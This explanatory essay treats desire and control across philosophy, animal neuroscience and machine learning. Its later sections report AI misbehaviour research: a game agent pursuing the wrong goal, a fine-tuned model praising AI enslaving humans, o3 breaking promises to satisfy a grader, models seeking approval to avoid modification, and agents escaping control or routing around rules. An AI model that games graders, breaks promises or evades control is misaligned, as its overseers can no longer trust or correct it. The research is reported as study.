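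Robert Stalnaker defined desire in terms of action. In his 1984 definition, quoted in Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to produce it if one's beliefs were true. This explains why a person who walks to a closed shop can be said to have wanted ice cream, since the walk would have led to ice cream if the shop had been open, as they believed.

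The best-known hard case is Warren Quinn's Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) describes him as getting no pleasure from this and being unable to give a reason for it. He fits Stalnaker's definition, but he doesn't seem to *want* the radios on. In Graham Oddie's version, a malevolent demon has put a chip in his brain. Some philosophers would require a desire to have the function of producing the action. This might exclude Radioman, unless the demon's design gives the chip that function.

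The definition may also leave out some real desires. Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, considers a parent who wants their daughter to pass her exams on her own. If the parent acted to bring this about, she would no longer be passing on her own. A defender of the definition can reply that the parent is still disposed to act but sensibly doesn't.

Even if desires aren't just dispositions, dispositions are good evidence of what a desire is for. *Getting what you want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown 2019) describes Millie, who is eating a cookie and says she wants some milk. The only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she has no inclination to drink it. The paper argues that she does want milk, but that drinking just any milk wouldn't satisfy her desire. Someone who knew only what Millie had said and brought her the spoiled milk would have misunderstood what she wanted.

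Timothy Schroeder explains desire through learning, developing Dretske's idea that a desire for food is the tendency of food to strengthen links between states and movements. In Schroeder's theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, so a creature desires whatever its learning system treats as a reward. As Pober describes this learning, the brain predicts how much reward is coming and compares that with how much arrives. If it predicted 4 and received 7, the difference of +3 raises the value it gives to whatever produced the reward, and makes the behaviour that led to it more likely. If the reward is smaller than predicted, the value falls.

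This excludes Radioman, as long as turning on radios doesn't reward him. It also implies that a creature could want sunny days without being able to move or feel anything, if it could represent them and learn in this way. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Three Faces of Desire* questions how Schroeder gets from learning to desire. In the technical sense, a reward is whatever causes this kind of learning, but in ordinary speech it is something a person deserves or has worked for. A theory of rewards in the technical sense may not explain much about rewards in the ordinary sense, or about desire.

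Pober offers the hard case of Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and feels sick at the thought, but tries some to be polite and loves them. Her brain treated the taste as a reward at the first bite, so it must already have been set up to do that. Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she had wanted frog legs all along. Schroeder could reply that she had wanted only tasty food and didn't know that frog legs were an example. Pober instead identifies desires with the brain's predictions of reward, so Marge starts to want frog legs once she expects to like them. The difference matters for addiction, where the brain keeps predicting more reward from a drug than the drug provides. Pober's version seems better for predicting what an addict will do next, while Schroeder's may be better for predicting what would satisfy them.

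Some philosophers think that to desire something is to see it as good. The third theory, T. M. Scanlon's, is a version of this view that appeals to reasons. Scanlon holds that, in one sense of "desire", a person desires something if the thought of it keeps occurring to them in a favourable light and drawing their attention to apparent reasons for it. Radioman sees no reason to turn on radios, so he has no desire of this kind to do so.

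Animals are the hard case because rats apparently want to get away from cats, but it is doubtful that they represent anything as good, let alone as a reason. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* defends the related view that desires are beliefs about reasons, and argues that this is consistent with hunger and weakness of will. The view is easier to accept for people than for rats, since a hungry person can think of their hunger as a reason to eat.

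According to another group of theories, a desire is any state with enough of the usual features of desire. This is probably closest to how people use the word, but to predict behaviour we still need to know which features are present. For example, Radioman's disposition is enough to predict what he will do when he next sees a radio, but to predict how Marge's habits will change, we need to know what rewards her.

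### How beliefs and desires produce a choice

Stalnaker's definition of desire mentions beliefs, and some definitions of belief mention desires. *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory* (1998) describes one on which believing something means being disposed to behave in ways that would best satisfy one's desires if it were true. Neither state leads to any particular action by itself. Decision theorists represent beliefs by probabilities and desires by utilities, and combine them in a formula for the expected utility of an action *a*:

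EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *o* is a possible outcome, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the person does *a*, and U(*o*) is its utility. Σ means adding up the results for all the outcomes. An idealised agent takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella and thinks there is a 40% chance of rain. Carrying it is a slight nuisance but keeps them dry, so taking it has a utility of 7 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains.

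- EU(take) = 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 7 = 7
- EU(leave) = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6

They take the umbrella. Suppose only the utilities change, so that getting soaked is worth 5 because they no longer mind it much. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8, and they leave it. Suppose instead that getting soaked is still worth 0, but the chance of rain is 20%. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, and they also leave it. The two changes have the same effect on the choice, which is one reason it is hard to infer goals from behaviour.

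The changes can also cancel out. If getting soaked is worth 5 but the chance of rain is 70%, leaving the umbrella is worth only 6.5, so the person takes it after all. The dislike of rain and the forecast together determine the direction of each choice, so it would be a mistake to say that the forecast merely informs the person.

Over a longer period, beliefs and utilities behave differently. Suppose the person thinks the chance of rain is 20% when it is 40%. After enough soakings they will probably raise their estimate, but they will still dislike getting wet, so they will go back to carrying the umbrella. Their habits eventually depend on their utilities and the actual weather, because their beliefs have come to match the weather. This distinction is close to Smith's, but it doesn't require a belief to change in response to a single perception. It works less well for beliefs that experience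 can't correct.

### Control without values

Real minds may not have separate probabilities and utilities. In the post on control, tsvibt tries to describe how elements steer a mind without assuming this separation. The word "values" would imply that the mind has fixed and separate ends, that it isn't fundamentally in conflict with itself, and that what matters is whatever remains stable after it has finished reflecting. A passing feature might matter more. tsvibt also wants "control" to cover the machinery that two agents could share even if they had opposite goals. That machinery affects what each agent thinks and does, but nobody would call it a value.

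tsvibt admits to not having a definition. One candidate is that control is when one element makes another do something, and another is that control is when an element selects something according to a criterion. tsvibt finds these unsatisfying, partly because "makes" and "selects" are no clearer than "control". Some of the candidates would also imply that a message controls anyone who reads it and updates their beliefs, which seems odd to tsvibt but might be right.

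Control often passes through a chain. A general controls privates by giving orders to a commander, who gives orders to them. In the same way, hunger may call on whatever plans a person's routes, which in turn calls on their memory of where the restaurants are. But not every change to one link passes control to the next. If someone rewrites a piece of code so that it does the same thing faster, they haven't controlled what it does when somebody else uses it. (tsvibt adds that this isn't quite right, since people may find new uses for faster code.)

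One link can have more control over behaviour without another having less. If two people throw rocks at a window at the same moment, each may cause it to break. So there may be no answer to how much of a walk to a restaurant was due to hunger and how much to memory.

One way to pass on control is to set a criterion that another element will apply, which tsvibt calls *criterial delegation*. Setting a thermostat to 68°F is an example. *Goal delegation* is the special case in which the criterion is an outcome for the other element to pursue. Setting a thermostat isn't goal delegation, because tsvibt reserves "goal" for elements that can act across a range of domains, and a thermostat can only switch the heating on or off. Another example of criterial delegation is adjusting a quantilizer, a proposed kind of decision-maker that picks at random from the actions it rates highly enough. Changing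 what counts as "highly enough" changes its criterion but not the kind of outcome it favours.

If someone tells a route-planning app to show only walks of under ten minutes, the app will apply that criterion and do nothing else. But a friend who agrees to get them some ice cream might phone the shop, try a petrol station or borrow a tub from a neighbour. Someone who hands over a goal gets help with problems they didn't foresee, but finds it harder to predict what the delegate will do. tsvibt thinks ambitious delegates are particularly hard to keep under control, because escaping control is more likely to help them get what they are after.

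An element can also exert a lot of force with very little effect on the outcome. In tsvibt's example, someone sets the thermostat to 90°F and turns on a window air conditioner. The room still gets hot, but the furnace has to work harder. Suppose keeping the room at 90°F takes 3 kilowatts without the air conditioner. If the air conditioner removes 1 kilowatt of heat, the furnace has to supply 4, and if a larger one removes 2, the furnace has to supply 5. The temperature is the same in all three cases, so someone looking only at the thermometer would not know the air conditioner was there, and would be surprised by how fast the room cooled if the furnace broke down. A person who wants a cigarette all day but never smokes one may be similar. The desire doesn't affect how many they smoke, but it may on the first evening they are too tired to resist.

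### Is control a matter of holding something steady?

One commenter, apparently Richard Kennaway, found tsvibt's use of "control" far too loose and would reserve the word for systems that keep a variable near a reference value despite disturbances. Such a system needs a way to sense the variable, actions that affect it, and a rule for choosing actions that bring it closer to the reference value. For instance, makers of slate tiles used to wet slabs of slate and leave them in the cold so that the freezing water would split them into sheets. The ice split the slate without controlling anything, while the workers controlled the slate because they did whatever was necessary to get it into the right form.

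This is a fair criticism of tsvibt's first candidate, which would count the ice. It also provides a test, which is to disturb the variable and see whether anything pushes it back.

The commenter also suggests that minds and bodies consist of very many control systems in layers. Each layer sets the reference values for the one below, down to the systems that control the muscles. A mind's purposes are its reference values, and they determine which way it pushes the world. This layering is similar to a chain of criterial delegation.

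tsvibt replied that minds might work this way, but that this would not explain where the reference values come from or what determines the language in which they are stated. Nobody can yet look at a human mind and point to the part that compares the world with a reference value. The commenter agreed that the upper layers are speculative. They are also the layers that would have to contain a desire for ice cream or a political ideal, so the theory is least developed where tsvibt most needs an answer. If the mind later changes its basic concepts, it may not even be clear which variable it was holding steady.

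The definition also leaves out some things that affect what a mind does. The losing air conditioner doesn't hold the room near its setting, so it apparently controls nothing, even though it makes the furnace work harder. Some goals, such as proving a theorem once, are not obviously about keeping anything steady. The mathematician could be described as reducing the distance between what they have proved and the theorem, but if any goal can be redescribed this way, calling it a reference value adds very little.

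A system may also hold a variable steady without representing its goal. The Watt governor kept steam engines running at a steady speed. As the engine sped up, a pair of spinning arms rose, and a linkage partly closed the throttle valve. The governor seems to meet all the commenter's conditions, but Ward denies that the angle of the arms represents an instruction to the valve, since the angle can move the valve in only one way. The speed at which the engine settled depended on the weight of the arms and the shape of the linkage, and no separate part of the governor represented that speed.

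## What do experiments show about changing an internal state and watching behaviour?

Anyone can see what each part of a Watt governor does, but researchers need experiments to find out how a brain or a trained network works. They have three main methods. They can *read a state out* by recording it and checking what it varies with. They can *set* a state from outside and observe what changes. They can also *change the value of an outcome* without directly manipulating the internal state, for instance by making a food disgusting, and see whether the behaviour that used to get it stops.

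Suppose a researcher finds Shea's wheeled device and does not know how it works. Reading its memory shows that the position register varies with the device's location. But the device might also have a spare register that copies the first one and affects nothing. The researcher could tell the two apart by changing their values, but not by reading them, since both would hold the same number. If the device is resting at the 10-metre mark and the researcher changes the position register from 10 to 8, the device rolls right and stops at 12, whereas changing the spare register does not move it.

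Neither test shows whether the device goes to the 10-metre mark in order to charge. To test that, the researcher could cut the power to the charger. The device would still return to the mark whenever someone moved it, at least at first, because its target doesn't depend on whether it can currently charge there.

The methods also help to separate beliefs from preferences. This is hard to do by observation alone, because someone who leaves their umbrella at home may believe it won't rain or may not mind getting wet. An experimenter who has changed only the belief or only the preference knows which one caused the change in behaviour.

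### Moving dots

Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, describe experiments that used the first two methods on MT, a small area of monkey cortex. The monkeys watched a patch of dots on a screen. On each trial some percentage of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, while the rest appeared at random places. The monkey then reported the direction by looking at one of two lights, and got a drink if it was right. More than 90% of neurons in MT are selective for the direction of motion, and neighbouring neurons mostly prefer the same direction.

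Newsome and colleagues first used a toxin to destroy 2 to 3 square millimetres of the area. The monkey then needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction, but only in the half of its visual field that the damaged side serves. It judged the orientation of stationary stripes as well as before. This shows that the area matters for seeing motion. But as they point out, the area might only have kept another area active, and that other area might have carried the signals about direction. The monkey also recovered within a week, with daily practice.

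The researchers next recorded 60 neurons in MT while two monkeys did the task, to find out whether MT's signals about direction were good enough for it. To compare a neuron with a monkey, they imagined an observer who sees only the firing of that neuron and of an "antineuron", identical except that it prefers the opposite direction. The observer always chooses the direction preferred by whichever fired more. In one session, the observer would have needed 4.4% of the dots to move together to be right 82% of the time, while the monkey needed 6.1%. For about three-quarters of the neurons, this threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's. So a single neuron often carried about as much information about direction as the monkey's answers did, though the monkey might not have been using that information.

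Salzman, Britten and Newsome dealt with this problem in their stimulation experiments. On a random half of the trials, they passed a weak current through a cluster of neurons that responded most strongly to the same direction of motion. If those neurons supply the signal for the judgement, the current should make the monkey report that direction more often. In one experiment, the current had the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots move that way, and in another, 20.1%. It had a statistically significant effect at 30 of the 62 sites tested in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 it shifted the answers in the predicted direction.

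The current probably didn't just make the monkeys look to one side, because the positions of the lights varied widely from one experiment to the next. The effect was also very local. At two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart, where the neurons preferred opposite directions, the current biased the monkey in opposite ways. When the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons didn't cover, most or all of the effect disappeared. According to *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of such studies, one advantage of showing the dots during stimulation is that the current adds to signals from a real picture, which may produce activity closer to what the brain normally works with.

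This is about as good as evidence for Level 3 representation gets in an animal, since the state carries information, the monkey uses that information, and changing the state causes a predictable error. But movement across the retina, movement of dots and movement of objects all occurred together in the experiment, so it doesn't settle which of them the neurons represent. The frog's small dark specks raise the same problem. The experiment also doesn't show that most motion perception depends on these neurons, as the researchers themselves warn, because they had matched the dots to the cells as closely as they could.

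### Spoiling a food

In these experiments the monkeys presumably wanted the drink just as much with the current on as with it off. Other researchers have instead changed what an animal wants and left its information alone.

Dretske explained why a rat presses a lever by saying that food strengthens a link between the internal state that indicates the lever and the pressing movement. If that were the whole explanation, giving the rat an aversion to the food afterwards should not change its pressing until it had pressed again and tasted the food. Adams and Dickinson tested this in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), using hungry rats that earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind whatever they did. The researchers then made the rats ill after eating, which gave some an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free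 food. Finally, they gave the rats the lever but no food.

The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. Illness in general can't explain this, because both groups had been ill and a later test confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty, because it led to nothing. So how much they pressed depended on which food they had learned to expect from pressing and how much they now valued that food. This looks a lot like a belief combining with a desire, although the experiment doesn't show where either is in the brain.

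In 1982 Adams found that the effect depended on the amount of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the food was aversive, but rats that had made 500 carried on much as before. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour *goal-directed* and the second a *habit*. Dretske's link between a state and a movement describes the habit fairly well, but not the goal-directed behaviour. An observer who watched both groups before the food changed would have had little reason to expect them to behave differently afterwards.

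Researchers have found it difficult to establish what produces a habit. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* found that rats were sensitive to devaluation when food became available every 90 seconds on average, but not when it became available every 15 seconds. The richer schedule also exposed the rats to more of the food, so a second experiment aimed to separate the effect of reinforcement rate from that of exposure. In people, overtraining may not produce habits at all. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to induce habits experimentally, including attempts to replicate the only earlier study that had induced them in healthy people by overtraining. In that study, volunteers pressed keys for M&Ms and Fritos over three days.

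The test can also mislead, because an animal that goes on working for an outcome may have a habit, or the experimenter may not have made the outcome bad enough. Suppose a snack has a utility of 10 and the act of pressing a key for it subtracts 2. If the person has already eaten a few and the next snack has a utility of only 5, someone acting entirely for the snack would still press. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that weak devaluation has led researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. A drop in responding is therefore better evidence of goal-directed action than continued responding is of habit.

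In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the researchers let mice drink their fill, for 45 minutes, of the flavour they had been earning. Mice with limited training then pressed less than they did after filling up on a different flavour. Without the second flavour as a control, the researchers couldn't have told whether the mice were tired of the flavour they had been earning or were just full.

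### Wanting salt for the first time

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) changed rats' bodies without giving them any new experience of the food being tested. Twelve rats first learned that whenever a certain metal lever came out of the wall, with its own sound, a solution about three times as salty as seawater would flow into their mouths through a tube. The rats turned away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by a sugar solution, which they liked, and a third was followed by nothing.

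After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium. None of the rats had been in this state before. The next day the researchers brought out the levers without any salt or sugar. The rats went up to the salt lever the first time it appeared and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They had not yet tasted salt in their new condition, and the lever had only ever meant something horrible to them. The injections didn't make them keener on the sugar lever, and they still ignored the third lever. When their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever lost most of its attraction.

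The rats were right, too. When they got the salty solution later that day, they showed signs of enjoying it, such as licking their paws, about 40 times as often as on any previous day.

If a cue's value comes only from past rewards, the rats should have stayed away from the lever until they had tasted the salt a few times and found it good. The fact that they didn't is also a problem for a theory like Pober's, unless the reward predictions he identifies with desires can change without new learning. Robinson and Berridge think the rats remembered the taste itself as well as how bad it had been. If the lever had come to mean only "something nasty is coming", a lack of sodium could hardly have made it attractive, so the rats' behaviour is evidence about content as well as desire.

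To describe the change, they use a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which Zhang and others published in 2009. Leaving out a term for later events, it is

*V* = *r* + log κ.

Here *r* is the value the animal has learned, κ is a factor that depends on its present bodily state, and *V* is how attractive the cue is now. Suppose *r* is −2. In the state in which the rat learned about the lever, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so *V* is also −2. If κ rises to 100, its natural logarithm is about 4.6 and *V* becomes 2.6. Multiplying *r* by κ wouldn't work, because −2 times a positive number is still negative. The formula doesn't explain why the change applied to the salt lever and not to the other two. For that, something has to connect this particular deficiency to this particular taste.

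That connection is probably why such cases are rare. Rats don't usually behave correctly in a new bodily state. Even with salt, earlier studies found that rats often failed to repeat actions that had produced it until they had tasted it again in the new state. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a distinctive cue makes the difference. The model paper describes similar results with flavours: salt-deprived rats sought out a bitter or sour liquid that experimenters had once mixed with salt. The same memory of salt can therefore make a cue attractive without affecting a learned action.

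Salt may be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that dopamine neurons in rats became less active than normal when the animals tasted salt, but responded strongly to it after sodium depletion. According to the paper, no other food is known to act as either a punishment or a reward depending on the state of the body. Laboratory rats almost never run short of salt, but wild animals often do, and elephants in Kenya reportedly follow the smell of volcanic smoke back to caves where they have eaten salty rock. Although sodium depletion was new to these rats, their ancestors had experienced it, and natural selection had probably prepared the rats for it. The experiment gives no reason to expect the same success with a need that no ancestor ever had.

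Robinson and Berridge also examined the brains of other rats, using a protein that marks recently active neurons. In rats short of sodium, seeing the lever raised levels of this protein by 1,700% in the nucleus accumbens, an area involved in motivation. The deficiency alone had a smaller effect. These measurements show which areas were active when the lever became attractive, but not whether their activity made it attractive.

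### Editing a board

Researchers can set the states of an artificial network much more precisely than those of a monkey. In an early example, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the next move in the board game Othello. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3", with nothing to indicate that there was a board or that the players had colours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

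The model could not have memorised all the games. The researchers trained another version only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. When they tested this version on the full range of games, it still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

To look for a board inside the network, researchers trained *probes*, small separate programs that predict from the network's internal activity whether each square is black, white or empty. Probes that only added up weighted activity were wrong on at least 20% of squares. More complex probes were wrong on as few as 1.7%. A complex probe might compute the board on its own from a record of the moves, but the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so training had evidently added information about the board. Even so, a successful probe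 shows only that the network contains this information.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the activity. They chose a square and nudged the network's activity *x* until the probe reported a different piece there, using the rule

*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*.

*L* measures the difference between the board the probe decodes and the board the researchers wanted, and α sets the step size, so each step moves the activity in the direction that reduces the difference fastest. Later layers partly undid the change because they could still use earlier activity, so the researchers had to repeat it layer by layer.

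The researchers then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Predictions that ignored the edit would have contained 2.68 errors on average, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The edited network averaged 0.12. On boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is more impressive because the network can't have learned what to do on these boards from examples, so it must have been using the state of each square in a fairly general way.

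A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that the simple probes had failed because they were trained to label pieces as black or white, while the network mainly represents a square as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. A black piece switches between "mine" and "yours" with each move, and a probe that only adds up activity can't easily track this. With the new labels, simple probes worked, and the researchers could change the network's predictions by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern of activity. An unsuccessful read-out may therefore mean only that the experimenter's categories differ from the system's. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) has since applied new kinds of probe to several other language models.

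Li and colleagues also used their edits to compare a network trained on random games with one trained on championship games. They changed one square at a time in each network's internal representation of the board and recorded how much less likely the network's top move became. For the first network, almost the only squares that mattered were those that made the move legal. For the second, many others mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned to predict good moves. The edits therefore showed that the two networks used their representations of the board differently. Li and colleagues suggest that an experienced player could guess the first network's task from its results alone.

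Editing a system's internal state can push it into a state it would never enter by itself, and its response may not show how it normally works. Geiger and colleagues describe a common precaution, the *interchange intervention*, which sets part of a network only to values it would have had with some other real input.

### The coin or the end of the level?

Researchers knew the network's task in the Othello experiments, but when they train a network to pursue a goal, they may not know which goal it has learned. In an experiment published in 2022, Langosco and others trained an agent to play a simple video game, rewarding it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still skilfully jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies.

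This method is similar to changing the value of an outcome. The researchers separated two outcomes that had always occurred together and watched which one the agent pursued, without changing anything inside the agent. The test does not show that the agent represented "the end of the level" as a goal, since a tendency to move right would produce much the same result.

In a more recent experiment, further training on one narrow task changed a network's behaviour on many others. In 2025 Betley and others *fine-tuned* a large language model, which means they trained an already trained model further on a narrower set of examples. They used 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws that were not pointed out to the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but when asked about other things, it sometimes praised the idea of AI enslaving humans or gave dangerous advice.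 It did something like this in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

Another version, trained on the same code but with requests in which the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, showed almost none of the wider change. The code was identical, so the wider change seems to depend on what writing it meant in the situation.

Wang and others at OpenAI looked for the cause inside such models in June 2025. They used a tool that separates a network's activity into features, and compared these before and after fine-tuning. One feature that had become more active was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it a "toxic persona" feature. When they increased it in the original model, the model began to give similarly harmful answers. When they reduced it in the fine-tuned models,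 harmful answers became less common. These results show that the feature has some control over the behaviour, though other features may also affect it. The label "toxic persona" is the researchers' interpretation.

One possible remedy, based on the example of the security class, is to make bad behaviour during training look like what the user asked for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe this as partly effective in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They add that, according to a 2026 paper by Dubiński and others, it can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

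### Whose preferences does a model follow?

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a problem like that of the coin. Developers often train language models with an automated *grader* that scores their answers. A model might learn to do what its developers intend or whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell from watching the model which of these it has learned.

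They solved this by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Neither set describes how AI models behave, because a model might simply imitate the behaviour described. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

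They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 as training went on.

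This experiment nearly reverses the one on rats. Adams and Dickinson changed how much the rats valued the food, but not their expectation that pressing would bring it. Højmark and colleagues tried to change the model's beliefs about who wanted what without changing its preferences, so that its behaviour would show which party's wishes mattered to it.

Telling the model in its instructions what the grader wanted would have been simpler, but a model might not believe this or might recognise it as a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward this. Changing one belief at a time also gave misleading results. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When they taught it that European law favoured a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must want to follow the law, and adopted the style. A model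 might similarly assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. Giving users and the grader opposite preferences rules this out.

For harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, they wrote the measure as a formula. Let *f* be one of the two styles, *G* the grader and *D* the developer, and let *R* be how often the model uses *f*. The gap is

*R*(*G* prefers *f*, *D* prefers the other) − *R*(*G* prefers the other, *D* prefers *f*).

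A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers compared odds instead of percentages because a model that already uses double quotation marks 95% of the time can't raise its rate much further. A rise from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by nine, as does a rise from 90% to about 98.8%. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during o3's training, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little.

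To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. They also tested a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

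Some doubts remain because fine-tuning changes many connections at once, and the researchers can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one party. Both sets of documents made the earlier o3 version break its promises much less, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty. The results also cover only coding tasks, and a model may behave differently in conversation.

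Reading the model's written reasoning is easier than examining its internal activity, but it misses cases. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed for the purpose, two versions of o3 mentioned a grader in 30 to 32% of their transcripts and acted to satisfy one in 39 to 42%. Internal activity can reveal more. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2026 that the internal states of its model Claude Fable 5 differ depending on how easy a training task is to cheat on. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training scores, which suggests that it was using the representation.

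None of these results shows whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it seeks approval only so that nobody will modify it. Such a model would behave like one that wants approval for its own sake while the grader had power over it. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to make approval useless for getting anything else and see whether the model still sought it, much as Adams and Dickinson devalued the food and left the lever in place.

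## What inside a mind could determine its final effects on the world?

The experiments on monkeys, rats and networks measured behaviour over minutes or days, such as how often a rat pressed a lever. In the April 2023 essay, tsvibt considers a much longer period and asks what determines the direction of a mind's final effects, meaning the differences it makes and will not later undo.

According to tsvibt, people easily swap this question for a simpler one without noticing, so tsvibt spends most of the essay rewording it. Replacing "mind" with "thing that has large effects" would include the whole universe, and "thing that has large effects for its size" would include a bomb. The essay settles on things that have large effects in the way that humanity has reshaped the Earth. This wording leaves open how such things work, so anyone who assumes, for instance, that they all search through possible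 plans has to argue for that separately.

### Two true but useless answers

A mind's effects depend on all its neurons or transistors, together with everything it encounters. The smallest set of causes that would be enough to determine those effects might be the whole mind and its surroundings, because nearly everything in a mind affects nearly everything else.

The answer is also at the wrong level. Someone who asks a friend "Why did you move your hand like that?" wants an answer like "I was trying to snap my fingers". A superintelligent listener could work this out from a list of which neurons fired and when, but the list would still not be the answer. tsvibt compares this to asking where addition happens in a computer. It happens in part of the processor, but also in memory if the numbers are very large, and it depends on the code. Answering "in the whole computer" would be correct but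 unhelpful.

In the Othello experiments, the researchers had full access to the network's activity from the start, but they could edit its internal representation of the board only after training probes to connect that activity to particular squares.

The other answer is to run the mind, see what it does and adjust it until the results are right. But nobody can check everything it does, and a bad first run of a powerful mind might leave nobody able to adjust it and try again.

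No one could learn from either answer how to get the effects they want, so tsvibt brings in an outsider who wants to specify the mind's effects and asks what inside the mind would let them do it. The answer seems to depend on who the outsider is, since someone with unlimited trials wouldn't need an answer. But almost any outsider, whatever effects they want, would have to learn much the same things about how the mind makes plans and decisions, and to that extent the question is still about the mind.

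The essay qualifies this. An outsider who changes the mind's training data might need to understand quite different things from one who alters its machinery or attaches more. This doubt seems serious. A dog breeder and a dog trainer can both produce a dog that herds sheep, but neither needs to know much of what the other knows.

### What the element would have to be like

Changing almost any element of a mind, or the whole mind, would change the mind's effects. Even changing a single memory changes a person's effects at least slightly. tsvibt therefore adds further requirements for an element to count as determining those effects.

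An element can determine a mind's final effects only if other elements don't override it. Shea's wheeled device tried random targets until it found its charger. A version of it could start trying new targets again whenever it failed to charge. If someone set this version's target register to 4, it would roll to the 4-metre mark, but it would soon change the setting and end up back at the charger. The register determines where the device goes next, but not where it ends up. If an element did determine a mind's final effects, most other details of the mind wouldn't change those effects, because the rest of the mind would be working towards them.

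The element must also be small relative to how much it determines, or the outsider would have to understand the whole mind to use it. The outsider must be able to know that the element determines the mind's effects, because they couldn't use it if they couldn't tell it apart from the elements that don't.

Finally, the outsider must be able to set it, preferably in terms of things they care about. For this reason tsvibt doubts that individual neurons or connection strengths could be what we are looking for. People care about things like their children's safety, and they would need some way to translate those concerns into values for neurons or connections.

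An idealised agent with a utility function comes closest to meeting all these requirements. Suppose such an agent has complete power over a valley, and its utility function gives a forest 9, a lake 5 and a car park 1. The agent will produce a forest, perhaps through thousands of decisions about soil, seeds and deer. If someone changes the lake's number from 5 to 12, the agent will use the same knowledge of soil and rivers to flood the valley.

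Three numbers are a very small thing compared with everything the agent does because of them. No other element overrides them, since the rest of the agent only works out how to get the highest number. Anyone who understands the design can know this in advance. They can also set the numbers, as long as "lake" means the same to them as the corresponding term does to the agent.

Suppose the outsider leaves the lake at 12 but, hoping to save the valley, adds a rule against using pumps. The agent digs a channel from the river instead, because it considers every possible way to get a lake and the rule excludes only pumps. tsvibt expects that agents will generally get around elements that specify particular actions in this way.

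The utility function determines the result in this example partly because the agent is all-powerful and its predictions are correct. If the agent wrongly predicted that a dam would hold, it might produce a swamp even though its utility function favoured a lake. So even here, the result also depends on the rest of the agent.

Someone who makes an agent and writes in its goal might say that they determine the mind's effects because they made it. tsvibt calls this a shell game, because a mind worth making will make discoveries by itself, and the maker still has to explain what determines the effects of what the mind does with them.

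### The goal and what makes it effective

By June 2023, tsvibt thought that the April essay had asked only part of the question. The essay had looked for something in a mind that works like a rudder, but a rudder can't steer without a boat. Similarly, talk of putting a goal into an agent suggests that the agent already has a slot for one. If someone wrote "forest 9, lake 5, car park 1" on a box and left it in the valley, the scores would have no effect on the valley.

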